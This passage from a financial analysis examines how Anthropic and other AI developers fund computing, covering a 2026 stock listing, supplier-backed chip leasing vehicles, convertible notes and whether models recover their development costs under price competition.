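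Most of Anthropic's computing bills are still to come. Suppose its sales stay at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and its costs other than computing stay at their 2026 average of $21 billion a year. That would leave $47 billion a year for computing, but its contracts require $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its $132 billion would cover the shortfall until about the spring of 2029, or until about the end of 2030 with the $117 billion from the listing. If sales fell by a quarter, the money would run out in late 2028 without the listing and in early 2030 with it.

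This calculation assumes that suppliers deliver everything on time and that Anthropic signs no new contracts. It probably will sign more, and Tully reported that it has also begun to buy some chips itself instead of renting them from a company that has already paid for them. At Epoch AI's prices, $117 billion would buy the servers and network equipment for almost five gigawatts of data centres. Future payments therefore explain why Anthropic wanted more money, but not why it wanted it in 2026.

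The timing makes more sense as insurance against being unable to sell shares later. Hindustan Times reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it plans for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold. Investors would be least willing to buy its shares then. Anthropic (2026) said that its draft filing in June gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. By November those conditions were poor. Bond yields were rising, few companies were listing, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 4.4 per cent in the week before the shares began trading. Anthropic still sold, although a company confident that it could raise money at any time could have waited for a better price.

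Anthropic could also draw on a $15 billion bank credit line and raise up to $77 billion by issuing convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. But much of this money came with conditions. Before the listing, Google had promised up to $20 billion more. It bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which reduced the remaining promise to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase likewise counted towards an earlier promise of $5 billion. Anthropic thus turned $12.5 billion that it might have received later into cash, as a company would if it worried that the conditions might not be met. The listing and private sale therefore added about $104 billion to the money it could call on, not $117 billion.

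More cash should reassure suppliers and lenders, too. A company that builds a data centre for Anthropic depends on the rent for years, and published accounts let lenders check whether Anthropic can pay. The evidence that this drove the listing is weak, however, because Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases before it sold any shares to the public. The prospect of a listing may have helped it reach those agreements, since its suppliers had known of the plan since June.

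A listing also helps staff and early investors, who can eventually sell their shares on the stock market. Anthropic named hiring and retention among its uses for the proceeds, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. But the founders were the only existing owners who sold shares in the offering, and their shares made up less than 2 per cent of it by value. If the main aim had been to let staff and investors sell, Anthropic could have listed without issuing new shares. Giving them a way to sell is a good reason to list, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic raised $117 billion.

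The managers may also have thought the price was high. In Myers's rule, a company sells shares when y > ΔN, and ΔN is negative if investors overvalue the company. It then gains from selling even if it has no project to spend the money on. Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion during the sell-off in technology shares. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* reported that orders had reached nearly seven times the shares available by the time of the sale, and that the final price was above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day. If they were worth that much, ΔN was positive, at about $8 billion, and Anthropic sold them for slightly too little. Two days of trading can't settle whether $1.5 trillion is the right value, but nothing so far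 suggests that buyers think they overpaid.

Future payments and insurance together best explain the sale. Anthropic did not need the money in 2026, but it could not be sure of raising it in 2028.

### When a supplier buys the shares

Many of the largest buyers of AI developers' shares also sell them chips or computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computing:

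1. The cloud company pays $10 billion and receives shares.
2. The developer pays the $10 billion back over two years as it uses the computing.
3. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales. If the computing cost it $6 billion to provide, it also reports a $4 billion profit.
4. The developer uses the computing to train models and serve customers, and reports growing sales of its own.
5. Investors raise the developer's valuation by half, and the cloud company's shares in it are now worth $15 billion.

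The cloud company has its $10 billion back but spent $6 billion providing computing, so its stake effectively cost $6 billion. Whether that was a good deal depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Anthropic expects the supply deal to cost more than $20 billion. For Anthropic, the arrangement looks a lot like a discount of up to a quarter on that deal, in exchange for shares.

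Critics call such arrangements circular and argue that they overstate demand. In the example, the cloud company would report the same $10 billion of sales even if the developer had no customers. Other investors might take those sales as proof of demand and pay for more data centres. If the cloud company's own finances then get worse, it invests less, the developer buys less computing, and the cloud company's sales fall further. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, circular financing has dominated the flow of money in the AI industry.

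Defenders reply that developers really use the computing and sell the results to other people. For Anthropic the numbers support them. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against a compute bill of $18.8 billion. Some of its customers are also its suppliers, and it has not named its largest ones. But its five largest customers brought in only about a quarter of its revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Even if all five were suppliers, the other customers paid it about $25 billion, enough to cover the whole compute bill. (Some of those customers may be start-ups that live on investors' money themselves.)

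OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give the reply less support. Its revenue of $13 billion was less than the roughly $17 billion it paid to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder. Investors had to cover the difference and all its other costs. Amazon and Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the money in its March 2026 funding round. By contrast, the seven technology companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately supplied only 22 per cent of what its listing raised. Five of the seven already sold it chips or computing.

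Investments by Amazon and Google can cover only part of Anthropic's future spending with them. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. If Anthropic spent every dollar of Amazon's investment with Amazon, it would cover 30 per cent of that commitment. For Google, which has invested or promised $43 billion against at least $121.3 billion of purchases, the figure is 35 per cent. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

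The computing Anthropic has already used is good evidence of demand, but its orders for later years are weaker evidence, because it can pay for all of them only if its sales keep growing.

Adding up the sales of all the companies involved would also exaggerate the size of the market. When a business buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the payment as revenue and then spends part of it on Amazon's computing, which Amazon counts as its own revenue. Anthropic earned 48 per cent of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. This double counting occurs in any supply chain, and the original customer's payment is still real.

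### A $72 billion loss without a payment

Anthropic raised some of its money from Amazon and other partners through convertible notes. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion with notes that the lender can exchange for 100 million shares, at $10 each. If the share price rises to $50, the lender can claim shares worth $5 billion. The developer then records a debt of $5 billion instead of $1 billion and reports the $4 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

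*Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes at the end of June 2026, but that the notes were worth $108.6 billion. Changes in the value of notes and similar instruments cost Anthropic $1 billion on paper in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and, as its valuation climbed towards $1 trillion, $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss in those six months was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

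The other shareholders do bear the loss, because the noteholder gets shares at an old, low price and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company. If Amazon had made an ordinary loan, it could have claimed only the $6.2 billion and interest. By June, the right to convert was worth an extra $102 billion to Amazon.

Amazon's notes became shares when Anthropic listed, so they will cause no more paper losses. Amazon ended up with 14.6 per cent of the company and Google with 13.4 per cent, before counting the banks' extra shares. Neither stake carries a general vote. If Anthropic issues new convertible notes and its share price rises again, the paper losses will return.

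### How far did private money postpone the need for public markets?

Private investors funded Anthropic to a much later stage than they fund most companies, supplying $141.1 billion before it listed. By then its operations were bringing in cash. OpenAI's $122 billion round was slightly larger than Anthropic's listing and private sale combined, so a developer can raise a record sum without listing on a stock exchange. OpenAI has used private money to put off its own listing until at least 2027.

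Very few private investors can put tens of billions of dollars into one company, and some of those depend on public markets themselves. Three companies supplied the first $110 billion of OpenAI's round. Nvidia can pay from its profits, but Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September. If Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI while borrowing to build data centres, bond investors are in effect providing part of OpenAI's equity.

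Private valuations also follow public ones. OpenAI's investors cut the price they would pay within weeks of the fall in AI shares, and CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported that OpenAI had first hoped for $1.5 trillion. A private company has no publicly traded share price, but the investors it negotiates with can see what its listed rivals are worth.

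Private rounds therefore postponed the need for a listing by several years, and Anthropic could probably have waited another two years. But private rounds did much less to reduce developers' dependence on financial markets overall. In November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, OpenAI was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

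## How do developers borrow against computing equipment they do not own?

Shareholders paid for only part of Anthropic's expansion. Lenders put up most of the money for the chips that Anthropic began leasing through Broadcom in 2026. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic.

That company is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which exists for one transaction and holds only that transaction's assets, contracts and debts. Its lenders must still judge whether Anthropic will pay its rent, but they know exactly which equipment they can seize if it doesn't, and no older debts compete with theirs.

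### The $34.5 billion chip deal

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a $34.5 billion debt package for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI describes how the arrangement works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease racks of TPUs for five years.
2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors and buys the racks.
3. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.
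4. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the racks, which are the lenders' collateral.
5. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom covers the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. This promise is called a backstop.

The lenders pay in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so they never have much money at risk without equipment to seize. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

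Atlas SP, a finance business owned by Apollo, put in $800 million of equity as the SPV's owner, according to Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*. That is just over 2 per cent of the SPV's money. Lenders normally want the owner to contribute much more, because the owner's money absorbs the first losses. Here they accepted less because they had Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's promise.

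Neither company has published the rent for these racks. If it repaid the whole debt in equal yearly instalments at an average interest rate of 6 per cent, it would be

$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06^−5) ≈ $8.2 billion a year

The true figure could be lower, because the lenders also count on the racks still being worth something after five years.

### What the backstop is worth

The SPV divided its debt into three classes, known as tranches:

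| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If money runs short, the SPV repays A1 and A2 before B. Banks bought the A1 notes. The buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance company, which needs safe, steady income to pay its policyholders. Both senior classes received private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range.

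Interest on $24 billion is $1.38 billion a year at 5.75 per cent, and would be $2.04 billion at the junior rate of 8.5 per cent. The difference is $660 million a year at first, and shrinks as the SPV repays the debt.

Broadcom's backstop, which the B lenders lack, accounts for only part of the $660 million. The A2 lenders would also be repaid before the B lenders, so they would have accepted less than 8.5 per cent even without the backstop. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to investors.

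The bound may be slightly too low. Communications Today reports that the B notes sold at full price, but The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* reports that buyers paid 98 or 99 cents on the dollar. On a five-year note with all principal repaid at maturity, that discount would raise the return to between 8.8 and 9 per cent. The comparison also assumes that investors would have taken on $30 billion more of Anthropic's risk at about the rate they charged for $4.5 billion, but they might have wanted a higher rate or refused.

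Broadcom, which takes the risk because it sells the chips, puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That is slightly less than the senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive. It is also less than nine months of Broadcom's operating cash flow at the rate of the three months to early May, when it generated $10.5 billion.

### Five data centres and a second backstop

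Other lenders financed the buildings for the racks. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud computing company, will rent and run for Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Computing capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
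| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

The money passes through more companies than in the chip deal. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to TeraWulf's project company, and the project company pays its lenders. Fluidstack's first lease there runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's TPU lease, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time.

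If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google, as the backstop, can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. *Anthropic Can’t Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation* (Park, 2026) describes a similar plan for a $15 billion site in Hubbard, Texas, which was still under negotiation in July 2026. Google was expected to guarantee lease and power payments in exchange for a fifth of the project.

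The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 per cent, much more than the A2 notes, even though Google's credit is excellent. One likely reason is that Google's backstop at Lake Mariner starts only when each building's lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The backstop also has limits and conditions.

### Hyperion and CoreWeave

A financially strong tenant can provide the backstop itself. In 2025, Meta formed a joint venture for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80 per cent of the roughly $27 billion project, and bond investors supplied most of the money. Meta rents the site for four years at a time. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the site has lost too much value, it must make up some of the difference, up to a cap.

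Communications Today notes that this guarantee let the project's bonds trade in line with Meta's own. Meta could have borrowed the money directly. Using the SPV instead gave it a way to leave early and kept most of the debt off its balance sheet, but Meta still bears much of the risk.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in August 2023, when it was a little-known start-up without Meta's credit. It borrowed another $7.5 billion in May 2024. Subsidiaries hold the chips and the customers' contracts, and the customers' payments repay the lenders. CoreWeave paid about 9.6 percentage points above the benchmark rate on the 2023 loan, but the margin had fallen to 4 points by July 2025, when it borrowed $2.6 billion to serve OpenAI.

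CoreWeave owns its chips through these subsidiaries, so it keeps whatever they are worth after it repays the loans, whereas Anthropic rents its TPUs. But both kinds of loan depend on a customer signing a long contract before lenders commit money. Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave, also has an interest in the company, and agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing that CoreWeave could not sell to others.

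### Larger deals on harder terms

In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for another SPV, which will buy Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The senior debt is about $43.5 billion (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). The junior debt is roughly $18 billion, half of it taken by Blackstone's funds (Observer, *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes*, 2026). The deal did not increase Anthropic's rent, because it transferred part of Anthropic's existing lease commitment.

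Junior debt without a backstop made up nearly 30 per cent of the total, up from 13 per cent in June, so investors took far more direct exposure to Anthropic. They also charged more for that exposure, with the junior debt yielding above 10 per cent.

Some of the increase came from the wider market. Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that average yields on investment-grade company bonds worldwide rose from below 5 per cent in early August to about 5.5 per cent in early October. The remaining increase of about a percentage point probably reflects the size of the deal and worries about Anthropic.

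The senior lenders were also nervous, despite the backstop. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading banks to lend more than $40 billion. They agreed only after a weekend of talks, higher interest rates and further assurances about Broadcom's support.

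Other companies were using the same kind of loan. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased a financing of Nvidia chips for SpaceX from the $40 billion first discussed to about $44 billion. Broadcom was planning a deal to help OpenAI buy the custom chips the two companies are developing. Nvidia had announced a partnership with six large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI, partly to help its customers buy its chips, according to The Business Times' *Broadcom amassing US$60 billion to fund chips for Anthropic*.

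Broadcom wants its own platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). At the price of the June deal, that much computing would require up to $700 billion.

### If Anthropic stopped paying

Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic could delay a default by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover quarterly lease payments on Broadcom's chips. UA.News reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. In that case, Broadcom could also convert them into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Interest on the full amount would be $3.8 billion a year at the lower rate and $5.5 billion at the higher one.

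Broadcom's loan may not be available when Anthropic most needs it. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults would make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit Anthropic's access to the notes.

If Anthropic defaults on the October deal, the SPV can claim the unpaid rent from Anthropic, alongside its other creditors, because Anthropic's parent company has guaranteed the rent. That could take years and recover little. Meanwhile, the SPV can sell the racks. If they sell for less than 72.5 per cent of the amount still owed on the lease, Broadcom must pay the difference.

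The table shows the result for every $100 owed, assuming senior lenders are due $72.50 and junior lenders $27.50. It excludes anything recovered from Anthropic.

| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Nothing | Nothing | $10 |
| $60 | $12.50 | Nothing | $27.50 |
| $30 | $42.50 | Nothing | $27.50 |

The SPV's owner loses its stake before any lender loses money. Losses in the June deal would fall in the same order, but the junior lenders would absorb less of them because Broadcom fully covers the A1 and A2 notes, which make up 87 per cent of the debt.

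Broadcom can also take over the lease. If it kept paying the rent, even the junior lenders could get their money back. But it would owe the full $100, whereas after a sale it is responsible for only $72.50. Taking over the lease makes sense only if Broadcom can earn at least $27.50 more from the racks than an outside buyer would pay for them. Even if it can't, it might take over the lease to keep lenders willing to finance its next deal.

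Much therefore depends on the price of used racks, which Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, thinks lenders underestimate. He compares chips to the aircraft of Spirit Airlines, which cancelled all its flights in May 2026. By November, a charter airline had received the first of three former Spirit planes.

The comparison with airliners is too favourable to TPUs. An airliner can fly for decades and many airlines can use the same model, whereas few companies have software that runs well on TPUs. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and buyers would then pay less for any chip. Google is the obvious buyer for used TPUs because it runs its own models on them, but it could offer a low price if no one else was bidding.

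Without Anthropic's payments, Fluidstack would probably also struggle to pay rent on the data centres, and its landlords' lenders would turn to Google for payment. Google would then have a reason to keep the TPUs running there, which might help the chip lenders.

Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the June deal and $43 billion on the October one. The combined $72 billion equals nearly seven quarters of its operating cash flow, though the two exposures will not peak together. The two suppliers would lose the most in other ways too. Reuters also reports that Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027, so Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to compensate lenders. Google would lose a major cloud customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares.

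The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has said that supplier guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system.

### Who can borrow this way?

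Anthropic's case suggests a developer needs a large, believable rent commitment and equipment that someone else would want. To borrow nearly the whole cost at a moderate rate, it also needs a supplier with strong credit.

Epoch AI sees the buildout as evidence that investors will lend against an AI company's future growth, because Anthropic announced it when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That is reasonable for the early data centre debt, but less so for the chip deal, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the borrowing. When the chip deal closed in June 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders, so the deal is little guide to what lenders would offer a developer without such revenue or equity funding.

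Consider a start-up that wants to buy 1,000 chips for $40 million. Its lender has no backstop and worries that the start-up will default after a year. At the 28 per cent yearly loss of value used earlier, the chips would then be worth $28.8 million in a normal market. If a hurried sale brought in 40 per cent less, the lender would get $17.3 million. Assuming that the start-up had repaid a fifth of the loan by then, the most the lender could safely advance is

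$17.3 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ $21.6 million

The start-up would have to provide the other $18.4 million itself. That is 46 per cent of the price, compared with 2 per cent equity in Anthropic's June deal. A lender that expected the chip shortage to last might offer more, but it would still want evidence that the start-up could make its payments.

Fixed costs are also high relative to the size of a small loan. Eight banks and four law firms advised on or arranged the June deal, according to Apollo. Their fees are a small part of $35 billion, but even a much simpler version of the same work would be expensive for a $20 million loan.

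A supplier has little reason to help with a $40 million order, which would not justify much risk or paperwork. Broadcom can justify a large risk to keep Anthropic as a customer because it expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year.

A small developer can more realistically rent from a cloud company such as CoreWeave. The cloud company buys the chips with money borrowed against its larger customers' contracts, so the small developer avoids the deposit and the loan. The developer could instead offer a supplier shares in return for a guarantee, as TeraWulf did with Google, but this would dilute its existing owners' stakes.

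## Why do investors fund a model that rivals can soon match?

If Anthropic stops paying its rent, lenders can sell the chips. Shareholders have nothing comparable to sell. Much of their money goes into developing models, and a model that leads the field in spring may have several cheaper equals by winter. So falling costs ought to frighten investors, according to an argument with four premises:

1. Rivals can match a new model within months.
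2. Matching the model costs them much less than it cost the leader to develop it.
3. Customers then move to the cheaper model, or the leader has to cut its price to keep them.
4. By that time, the leader hasn't earned back what it spent.

Followers usually match a leader within months and at much lower cost, so the case for investing in the leader depends on how quickly its customers leave and how much it earns in the meantime.

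### The fall in chip shares in January 2025

This prospect alarmed investors after DeepSeek launched a free assistant in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by $589 billion, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* noted that the loss was more than double the previous one-day record, which Nvidia also held.

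Investors worried that cheap Chinese models might take business from American developers, and that the boom in data centre spending might end if good models needed less computing. Only the second possibility directly threatens Nvidia, because it can sell chips to whichever developers win.

That second worry proved wrong for at least the next two years, judging by spending plans. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that Amazon planned capital expenditure of $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. All three had raised their plans by the autumn. The five hyperscalers together spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). DeepSeek itself later raised $23 billion. The worry about competition has proved more accurate.

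### When does a model pay for itself?

In August 2025, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, Amodei discussed treating each model as a business with its own profit and loss account. This makes AI developers' losses seem less alarming, because a developer can lose money every year even though every model earns more than it cost.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and earns $200 million after the cost of serving it. If the next model costs $1 billion, the developer can put in the $200 million but must raise the other $800 million from outside. If the next model costs $200 million, it needs to raise nothing. In general,

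outside capital needed = cost of the next model − what the current model earns after serving costs

or zero if the result is negative. In the example, the model earns twice what it cost, so the developer can pay for its own growth as long as each model costs no more than twice as much as the last.

Amodei gave an example with larger numbers in a 2026 interview with Patel, where he said, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve. The next model costs $10 billion, so the company is $7 billion short.

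On this account, the losses end when training budgets stop growing so fast. Patel objected that a developer has to keep training better models to have any margin. Amodei replied that budgets must level off eventually, because the economy can't support endless increases, and that developers would still improve their algorithms. A developer that levels off before its rivals still takes a risk.

How quickly rivals match a model affects how long it can earn money. If the $100 million model earns its $200 million evenly over a year, it recovers its cost in six months. If a rival matches it after three months and every customer leaves at once, it has earned only $50 million. But if customers leave gradually, so that earnings halve every three months after the match, the model earns another $72 million, bringing the total to $122 million and covering its cost.

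OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not pay for itself. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 in December. The estimate covers all OpenAI's products, because the company doesn't report revenue by model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion, or $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Recovering that would have taken ten months at the same rate, but GPT-5.2 arrived after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of its release.

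The four-month research period is arbitrary, because some earlier work also went into GPT-5 and some of the $5 billion will benefit later models. Still, GPT-5 would have broken even only if OpenAI had attributed less than half of that spending to it, before counting pay for the staff who ran and sold the model.

### Do the 2026 accounts meet the condition?

Anthropic doesn't publish a profit for each model either, but Amodei's interview suggests a way to test whether a whole company's revenue covers its computing. He imagined a developer that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it to serve customers. That half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the developer has $50 billion left after paying for all its computing. If customers want less and serving them takes only $30 billion of the computing, revenue is $90 billion, which is $10 billion less than the developer's total computing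 bill.

More generally, revenue covers the compute bill when

research's share of computing ≤ gross margin on serving

In the example, the margin is 67 per cent, so the developer can afford to put up to two-thirds of its computing into research.

| | Research's share of computing | Gross margin on serving | Does revenue cover the compute bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 47% | 33% | No |
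| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At least 81% | Yes |

The margins account for the cost of serving free users. OpenAI's research share is based on Sevilla and colleagues' estimate that inference made up $8.8 billion out of a total compute bill of roughly $17 billion.

The test leaves out staff and other costs, but Anthropic passes even with those included, since its operations have brought in cash in 2026. As recently as December 2025, its own optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI still seems to fail the test, because it planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 and its annualised revenue in September was only about $40 billion.

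Anthropic met the condition because its sales grew faster than its spending. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while the compute bill was 4.3 times as large. If compute spending quadruples again over the next year and other costs stay at $21 billion, revenue will have to grow about 27 per cent a quarter, to 2.6 times its third-quarter rate, to cover them. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from more than 100 per cent in the second. Anthropic could therefore meet the condition in 2026 and fail it in 2027 even if none of its models does badly.

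### How far can rivals push prices down?

Suppose two developers have equally good models that each cost $2 per million tokens to run. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take every customer. They undercut each other until the price reaches $2, and then neither earns anything to cover its research. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that the AI market comes unusually close to the conditions for this paradox, because the leading models are similar, cost similar amounts to develop and run, and are easy to swap.

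By one calculation, if developers earned a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of infrastructure spending in five years. That looks too pessimistic, because net profit is normally calculated after depreciation. A company with a net margin of 5 per cent has therefore already covered the wear on its data centres out of its revenue.

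Amodei expects something closer to Cournot competition, in which a few companies each decide how much to supply and the price settles at the level where customers will buy all of it. He compares AI to cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large companies with decent profit margins. A newcomer would have to risk perhaps $100 billion to enter a market that its arrival would make less profitable.

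The number of companies matters a great deal in this model. Suppose serving still costs $2 per million tokens, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $20. With n identical developers, the price is

(20 + 2n) ÷ (n + 1)

| Developers | Price per million tokens | Gross margin | Each developer's gross profit, compared with three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | 82% | 4 times |
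| 3 | $6.50 | 69% | The same |
| 7 | $4.25 | 53% | One quarter |

With seven developers, a 53 per cent margin still looks healthy, but each developer has only a quarter as much money for research. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggested there might be five to seven top laboratories, partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX care less about profiting from their models. It still described AI as unlikely to become a pure commodity, because developers specialise and have different amounts of computing power.

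Cournot's model suits companies that order capacity long in advance and then sell all of it, as AI developers did in 2026. If developers had idle chips, they would have more reason to undercut one another's prices, and Bertrand's model would fit better.

### What protects a leader?

Some customers will pay much more for a slightly better model. *Rising AI costs drive businesses towards cheaper models* (Soni, 2026) reports Citi's finding that Chinese models cost as little as $0.18 per million tokens, while the top models cost $4 on average. On a programming task that uses a million tokens, the $3.82 difference equals the cost of just over two minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the expensive model is worth it if it saves a few minutes of corrections.

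The same premium is hard to justify for routine work. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's technology chief, said that frontier models were already good enough for about 90 per cent of the company's tasks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Once an open model can do those tasks, Tinder has little reason to pay extra for a frontier model to do them. A leader can keep charging high prices only if customers keep finding harder work for its models.

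Customers may stay with a developer after its technical lead is gone. PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but argued that companies had built Claude Code too deeply into their software processes to replace it easily. Narayanan and Kapur list other reasons customers stay, including stored conversations, custom workflows, long contracts and habit. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users complained that it brought the model back. These reasons mostly keep customers with products rather than with the underlying models, so Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to make their profits from products.

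Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, Financial Express reported, meaning that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of its larger customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. But high retention doesn't show that customers are loyal, because a company that spends nine times as much with Anthropic may also have started spending heavily with OpenAI.

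Some of the revenue may even come from rivals trying to catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how much it earns from developers who use Claude's answers to train rival models. If Anthropic stops them, it will lose those sales.

The shortage of computing also protects leaders, because a rival with an equal model can't take customers it has no chips to serve. But the advantage goes to companies that secured chips before prices rose. Expensive short-term computing pushed Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported that the company expected to use more of it in the near term.

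Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. They cite the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. AI capacity is growing far more slowly, and demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply, so a glut doesn't look close. But an investor who expects to hold the shares for ten years can't rely on the shortage lasting.

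Finally, a leader can use its best model in its own research before anyone else has it. Anthropic spent about $9.6 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If Claude made that work 20 per cent cheaper, the saving would be $1.9 billion in six months, regardless of sales. The advantage over rivals is smaller than that saving, because they can buy the model once it is on sale. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several had reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

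A leading company could keep its best model to itself, but would give up the revenue from selling it. Amodei concedes that if AI becomes able to develop new models largely on its own, that ability could spread through the economy and leave no company with an advantage.

### Price cuts and lost customers

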